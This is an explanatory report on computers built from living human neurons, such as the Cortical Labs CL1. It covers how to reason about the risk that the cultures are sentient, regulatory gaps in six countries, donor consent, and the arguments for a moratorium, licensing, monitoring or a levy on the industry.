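The expected number also doesn't measure suffering, since a sentient culture might feel very little or have mostly pleasant experiences. The number is proportional to the assumed probability, so a 0.001% chance would give 0.02 and a 1% chance would give 20.

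A risk-neutral person cares only about the expected total, so they should treat the two columns alike. If gentler feedback would prevent all the harm and costs the site $10,000 a year, it is worth buying as long as sparing one sentient culture is worth more than $5,000.

A risk-averse person should worry more about the shared chance than about separate chances. One way to represent this is to have the badness of an outcome rise with the square of the number of victims. The average badness is then 0.001 × 2,000² = 4,000 for the shared chance and about 6 for separate chances. Squaring is hard to justify, though, because one culture's pain is no worse for it when others are also in pain. A milder approach is to count every victim equally but double the weight of the worst outcome. The shared chance then counts as 0.002 × 2,000 = 4 victims instead of 2.

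Other people ignore very small probabilities, and might dismiss a 0.1% chance that the cultures are sentient. But adding units doesn't change that chance, so they would also have to dismiss it at a site with a million units, where the worst outcome would be two million sentient cultures a year. And someone who insures their house against a one-in-1,000 risk of fire can't easily say that a one-in-1,000 risk is too small to consider.

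Avoiding the units also carries risks. Suppose testing drugs on them would spare 100 mice a year from experiments, and each mouse would have been hurt as much as a sentient culture might be. Mice are almost certainly sentient, so a risk-neutral person should prefer the units, with two expected victims instead of 100. Someone who considers only the worst case should prefer to use the mice, because the units could have 2,000 victims. If the units only play games, they spare no mice, so there is much less benefit to weigh against the risk to the cultures.

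People have a reason to investigate before the site grows, whatever their attitude to risk. Because the cultures are so alike, one good study of a few of them could inform decisions about the whole site. The 20-unit rack in Singapore would use 40 cultures a year at the same replacement rate. Expanding to 1,000 units would make the worst outcome 50 times as large without making it less likely.

Science can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Birch would therefore have a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens hear from experts and then apply his four tests. He thinks governments are best placed to organise such panels, but universities and other organisations could hold their own. Cortical Labs and DayOne could hold one before deciding whether to expand.

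## Who governs the making and use of these systems?

No country appears to have a law written for computers made with living neurons. Existing rules protect people who donate cells, patients who receive treatments and animals in experiments. A culture in a CL1 is none of these, so for most of its life no regulator checks how anyone treats it.

### From a donor's blood to a rented culture

The neurons in a CL1 start as human blood cells, according to The Business Times' *Human brain cells run new data centres in Singapore, Melbourne*. If an Australian donates the blood for research, state law covers taking the sample, and an ethics committee normally reviews the project. The committee follows the National Health and Medical Research Council's (NHMRC) National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research. It checks that the donor understood and agreed, and that the researchers will protect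 the donor's privacy.

A laboratory then turns the blood cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into neurons. If a university does this, its ethics committee may ask where the cells came from, but the National Statement does not address whether the neurons could have interests of their own. A private company that takes no public research money generally follows the statement by choice, or because a partner requires it.

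Suppose the cells then go to Singapore. Frozen stem cells and an empty unit are easier to ship than a living culture, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that the National University of Singapore's medical school grows the cells for the Singapore rack. Border officials mainly check whether a shipment could carry disease and do not ask what the neurons will compute.

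Selling the CL1 raises few further questions. It must meet ordinary safety rules for electrical equipment. Medical regulators would get involved if Cortical Labs claimed that the device could treat or diagnose patients, but the company sells it for research and computing.

Oversight is weakest when customers use the neurons remotely. Cortical Labs advertises its cloud service as a way to work with neurons "without the need for a specialized lab". A university researcher may need an ethics committee's approval to use it, but a game developer working alone has no committee to ask. The Swiss company FinalSpark does not require customers to say how they intend to use its organoids, according to *Neural organoids*, a May 2026 report by Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

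When the culture dies or the customer has finished with it, staff dispose of it as biological waste. Waste rules are meant to prevent infection, so they cover how to sterilise the dish but not whether to sedate the tissue first.

### What the law covers in six places

| Place | What existing rules cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Taking tissue from donors; ethics review of research | The culture's own interests; most private computing |
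| Singapore | Biomedical research and tissue banks | Possibly computing tests that do not study health |
| United States | Federally funded research on people and traceable samples | Most work on anonymous cells; most private companies |
| United Kingdom | Donated tissue and embryos | Anything grown from human cells outside the body |
| European Union | Tissue used in patients; donors' data; research animals | Neural tissue used as a computer |
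| Japan | Ethics review of research on donated samples; cell therapies | Neural tissue used as a computer |

The gap in British regulation is the best documented. The Human Tissue Act 2004 explicitly excludes material created outside the human body, so the Human Tissue Authority regulates a skin sample but not the neurons that a laboratory grows from it. Stem cells can come from donated embryos, but the fertility regulator's responsibility ends once scientists take the embryo apart. Britain's law on animal experiments protects only living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses.

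A commenter on *Brain Farming is No Longer Hypothetical* urged people to write to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), claiming that it was reviewing its rules because its 2016 regulations would expire in October 2026. This claim is unconfirmed, and those regulations are separate from the National Statement, which dates from 2007 and has had several updates. The NHMRC deals with health and medical research, so new research rules would not automatically apply to a company that rents out cultures for computing.

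Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act mostly defines research by its purpose, such as studying how to prevent or treat disease. A test of whether neurons can run a data centre's workload may not qualify, even if a medical school runs the test. A doctoral student at the university's Centre for Biomedical Ethics commented on the same post that they had first learned of the project by reading it. The post's author asked whether the university's reviewers had known that the research prototype might lead to commercial deployment. The student promised to find out, but the thread contains no answer.

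In the United States, the Common Rule, the main federal rule on human research, generally does not apply when researchers cannot identify the cell donor. The European Union's tissue law covers cells that doctors will put into patients. European ethics reviewers are still learning about the subject. CHANGER, a project that trains them, scheduled a three-hour session on organoids and the relevant law for 21 October 2026.

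### What the main guidance leaves out

Where there is no law, researchers rely on guidance, most widely the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. The 2021 version exempts most organoid work from specialised review. According to a 2024 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, it also tells researchers to "be aware of any ethical issues that may arise" as organoids become more complex. The 2025 update mainly tightened the rules on stem-cell models of embryos. Neither version specifies what a company should check before renting neurons to the public.

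In 2021, four years before Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report on neural organoids. It covered consent, animal welfare, oversight and public engagement (Montojo, 2026, *From Principles to Practice*). The report concluded that organoids were extremely unlikely to become conscious or feel pain in the foreseeable future, and that scientists should revisit the question regularly as the tissue became more complex.

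The US National Science Foundation requires teams that apply for its organoid computing grants to include an ethicist, who can object before an experiment begins. But the requirement applies only to teams that want the foundation's money, and an ethicist on the team usually has no power to block an experiment.

The Nuffield Council's 2026 report is the most useful of these documents for SBI, because it discusses FinalSpark and the CL1 by name. It advises the British government not to legislate yet. The council argues that current organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience, and it knows of no other evidence that they need legal protection. It recommends relying on guidance for now and keeping the question under review. It also wants research institutions to record all their organoid work, because nobody currently knows the full extent of this work in British laboratories.

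This is a reasonable response to the evidence on sentience. It is a less convincing answer to the problem of commercial incentives, because a company has less reason than a university to follow voluntary guidance that would drive away customers. The recommendation on records also covers only research institutions.

In October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced an alliance to write the guidance (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*). Members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the government unit that licenses animal experiments. The alliance will consider organoids linked to "computational technologies", so it could cover SBI. But if it defines its subject too narrowly, it could miss the CL1, which uses flat cultures rather than organoids.

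### Calls for international oversight

In November 2025, 17 scientists, ethicists, lawyers and others published an article in *Science* calling for a continuing international process to follow and guide the field. That month, 70 people met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering 50 years earlier. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports on the meeting, which the foundation helped to fund.

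According to the report, existing bodies miss things because university committees review one project at a time, professional societies update their guidelines slowly, and national academies study the subject only when someone pays them to. No international body monitors the field. Participants wanted a system, funded for five to ten years, that would track new abilities, write practical guidance and train reviewers. They also wanted regions to share authority so that Western bioethics would not be imposed on everyone.

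The foundation's description of "remarkable convergence" at the meeting may make the outcome sound firmer than it was. Sergiu Pașca, who convened the meeting with Hank Greely, described the goal as getting people together to "start brainstorming", according to KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026). The next stage is a two- to three-year process to draft guidelines and set up monitoring.

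The plan would rely on funders, journals and professional societies to make researchers comply. A journal can refuse to publish an experiment that nobody reviewed, and a funder can withhold a grant. Neither can do much about a customer who rents a culture without a grant and never publishes anything. An international system that covered commercial SBI would need help from governments or the companies themselves.

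SBI researchers have made their own commitments. The Baltimore Declaration, which came out of the field's first workshop in 2022, calls on scientists to develop organoid intelligence while guarding against emergent consciousness and protecting donors, according to *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*. The declaration does not specify when they should stop. The October 2026 organoid intelligence conference in Washington does not appear to have produced a statement on governance.

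### Did the donors agree to this?

People who gave tissue for biomedical research may not know that biocomputers now use their cells, which Nature's *Researchers are building computers that run on brain organoids* (2026) calls a major ethical issue that the field has neglected. These donors may have grounds for complaint even if the neurons never feel anything.

Many donors signed a broad consent form, which allows a wide range of future research without listing projects. Most tissue banks do not mention brain organoids when they ask for consent, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2024 briefing. Cortical Labs does not appear to have published the form its donors signed, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentioned computing.

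Whether broad consent covers commercial computing depends partly on the wording. A form that allows "medical research" would cover using neurons to test an epilepsy drug, but probably not renting them out to play Doom. A form that allows "any research, including by companies" might cover developing the CL1, but it wouldn't cover running a paying customer's routine workload, because that isn't research.

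In 2011 the Nuffield Council proposed a stricter test, which accepts broad consent if donors knew the range of possible uses and had a chance to set limits. Older consent forms probably fail this test for SBI, because hardly anyone foresaw computing as a use. The law may be more lenient. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a patient, John Moore, did not own the valuable cell line that researchers had made from his spleen, although his doctor should have told him about the commercial interest.

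Evidence about what donors want is mixed. In an American study, some participants saw a brain organoid as an extension of the donor. In discussions across several European countries, most participants wanted some restrictions on broad consent and wanted to know who would own the tissue and who would profit. But some participants in a 2017 British exercise thought asking donors about each use would put people off donating. No one has yet run a public consultation on neural organoids in Britain.

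Two alternatives give donors more control. With tiered consent, the donor chooses from a list of uses at the start. With dynamic consent, researchers contact the donor again when a new use comes up. Dynamic consent costs more, and it's impossible if the laboratory has removed every link to the donor's identity.

For new donors, a tiered consent form with a separate box for commercial computing would solve most of the consent problem at almost no cost. Old cell lines are harder to deal with, but a company could afford to replace those with doubtful consent. It would need only a few new donors, because stem cells multiply and one donor can supply a very large number of cultures.

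Withdrawal is difficult for the same reason. A tissue bank can destroy a stored sample, but it may be unable to recall a cell line it has already sent to laboratories around the world. SBI companies could still offer to stop growing new cultures from a donor's cells, and the last culture would then die within about six months. To do this, they would have to keep a secure record of which donor each line came from.

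### The case for a moratorium

*Brain Farming is No Longer Hypothetical* proposes an immediate moratorium on using neural tissue as commercial computing infrastructure. The moratorium would bar companies from building data centres that depend on living neurons, but would allow research to continue in regulated settings without ties to widespread commercial use.

The argument does not depend on today's cultures being sentient. It is about incentives, and it is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. Suppose the Singapore site grows to 1,000 units and rents all of them at the $2,200 a month reported in August 2026. Its income would be:

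1,000 × $2,200 × 12 = $26.4 million a year

If evidence of sentience then emerged, a regulator would have to ask the company to give up that income, and the company would have a strong motive to dispute the evidence. Today the same site has one research rack, so restricting it would cost very little. Farming is a discouraging precedent. Many governments accept that pigs and chickens can suffer, but intensive farming continues because so many people depend on it.

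The author also wants journalists to report the gap in the rules, and donors to be told where their cells may end up. The post suggests briefing DayOne's investors and the banks handling its planned share sale on the ethical and regulatory risks. This could work faster than legislation because investors can ask questions before any parliament votes.

The hardest practical problem is deciding what counts as commercial computing. If a drug company rents 50 units to see how a compound affects learning, the use is commercial and involves computing, but the company is studying the neurons. A logistics company that rented the same units to plan delivery routes would care only about the routes. A workable rule could therefore depend on whether the customer is paying to learn about the tissue or to use its output.

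Under that rule, a moratorium would barely affect Cortical Labs' current business, because its customers are mostly researchers. It would mainly stop the company from taking the next step.

### What would be lost?

The strongest reasons to permit the use of neural tissue are medical. Many brain drugs that work in animals fail in people, partly because animal brains differ from ours. Pașca and other researchers studied Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, in fused organoids and found a drug that corrected how the affected neurons migrated. The drug is now in animal safety tests, which could lead to human trials. Undark reports that the US Food and Drug Administration announced in April 2025 that it would promote organoids as an alternative to animals in drug safety tests. Later that year, the National Institutes of Health committed $87 million to a centre for standardising organoid methods.

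Neural cultures could also make drug tests fairer. Christopher Gyngell, a bioethicist who has written with Cortical Labs' chief scientist, says that most cell lines used in medical research come from people of European ancestry, which may make some side effects with a genetic basis harder to spot. In Science in Public's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*, he suggests testing drugs on more diverse cell lines.

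The effect on animals is less certain. Researchers who transplant human organoids into rats or mice may use more animals. Growing organoids can also use animals, because Matrigel, a common support gel, comes from mouse tumours. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites an estimate that one mouse yields enough gel for between 64 and 192 organoids, so a thousand organoids would need gel from about 5 to 16 mice. If those organoids replaced hundreds of animals in experiments, fewer animals would still be used overall.

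A moratorium that exempts research would preserve nearly all these benefits. It would mainly delay cheaper or less energy-hungry computing, and no published benchmark yet supports the claim that these systems offer it.

Medical laboratories could lose out indirectly, because income from computing customers might pay for better units and lower the price laboratories pay, much as video games did with graphics chips. The size of this loss depends on demand for the computing, and so far few customers seem to want it.

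Critics can also point out that we have no evidence that present systems feel anything. Even the Stanford tissue that models a pain pathway lacks the circuitry needed to feel pain, according to Alta Charo, a law professor and bioethicist quoted by KIOS. This is a good argument against an emergency ban based on present suffering, but it does not address the argument about incentives, which concerns the more complex tissue companies might use later.

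### Would the work just move elsewhere?

One commenter on the moratorium post worried that a ban would fail if even a few countries allowed the data centres and others let their residents buy the service. Remote access makes it easy to buy from abroad. If Australia closed the Melbourne site, a customer in Sydney could log in to a rack in Singapore. Just as many cultures might then run, but with less oversight.

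A country could reduce this problem by regulating purchases as well as sites, so that companies within its borders could not buy computing done by neurons kept abroad. Tissue banks can help too. The Nuffield Council recommends that British banks refuse overseas requests if the planned use would not meet British legal or ethical standards.

The risk that regulation will push this work to other countries is probably smaller now than it will be later. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark are the two main companies that rent out human neural tissue, so rules in Australia and Switzerland would cover much of the supply. A company that moved would also have to find skilled staff and a reliable source of cells. Once a dozen companies in different countries offer the service, each government will be able to argue that regulating alone is pointless.

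### Four alternatives to a ban

Governments could also regulate the industry without stopping it. Each option below would ask something different of Cortical Labs today:

| Option | What the company would have to do now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Get permission for each site and accept inspections | No regulator yet has the mandate or the expertise |
| Capability triggers | Check each new type of tissue for features agreed in advance | Scientists disagree about which features matter |
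| Monitoring duties | Record and report cell lines, numbers of cultures, stimulation and customers' purposes | Records alone do not stop anything |
| Earmarked levy | Pay a share of its revenue towards independent research on sentience and welfare | Raises little while the industry is small |

Licensing gives the public the most control short of a ban. Britain already licenses animal experiments, and a similar system could require a company to justify how it stimulates its cultures, explain how it disposes of them and prove that donors consented. A full licence would be excessive for flat cultures that are almost certainly not sentient. A short registration form might be enough for those, with a full licence required for more complex tissue.

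Capability triggers could require a review only when a system develops certain features, such as a working brainstem or sleep-wake cycles. Today's CL1 cultures have neither, so the company that makes them could carry on as before. The triggers should depend mainly on the tissue's structure and activity, because how well it scores on tasks is a poor guide to sentience.

This option needs monitoring, because a trigger only works if someone checks for it. Monitoring would be easy for Cortical Labs, whose software already controls the stimulation and records the spikes. It would be a bigger change for FinalSpark, which would have to start asking customers what they are doing. Companies could report trade secrets to a regulator in confidence, since they could reasonably object to publishing them.

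The levy, suggested by a commenter, would tax spending on biological computing to fund research on the ethical problems the industry creates. A rack of 20 units, all rented at $2,200 a month, would bring in $528,000 a year. A 5% levy on that would raise $26,400, which is less than one researcher's salary. With 1,000 units at the same rent, it would raise $1.32 million a year. The levy would therefore raise the least money now, when the research would be most useful. A fixed minimum payment or a public grant could fund the research in the early years.

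The post's author replied that a moratorium should come first because no institution yet exists to enforce the alternatives. But a moratorium would also need someone to enforce it and to decide which customers were doing research. Reporting duties and triggers would require fewer new institutions and would give regulators the information they need to decide whether a ban is justified. But they would restrain the industry only if governments set the triggers and the consequences before the revenue arrived. If governments are unlikely to do that, the case for pausing commercial expansion is stronger.

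The post proposes that someone formally ask regulators whether their mandates cover the commercial use of human neural tissue for computing, a question they could answer without any new law. If every agency in Australia and Singapore answered no in writing, the two governments could no longer assume that another department was handling it.
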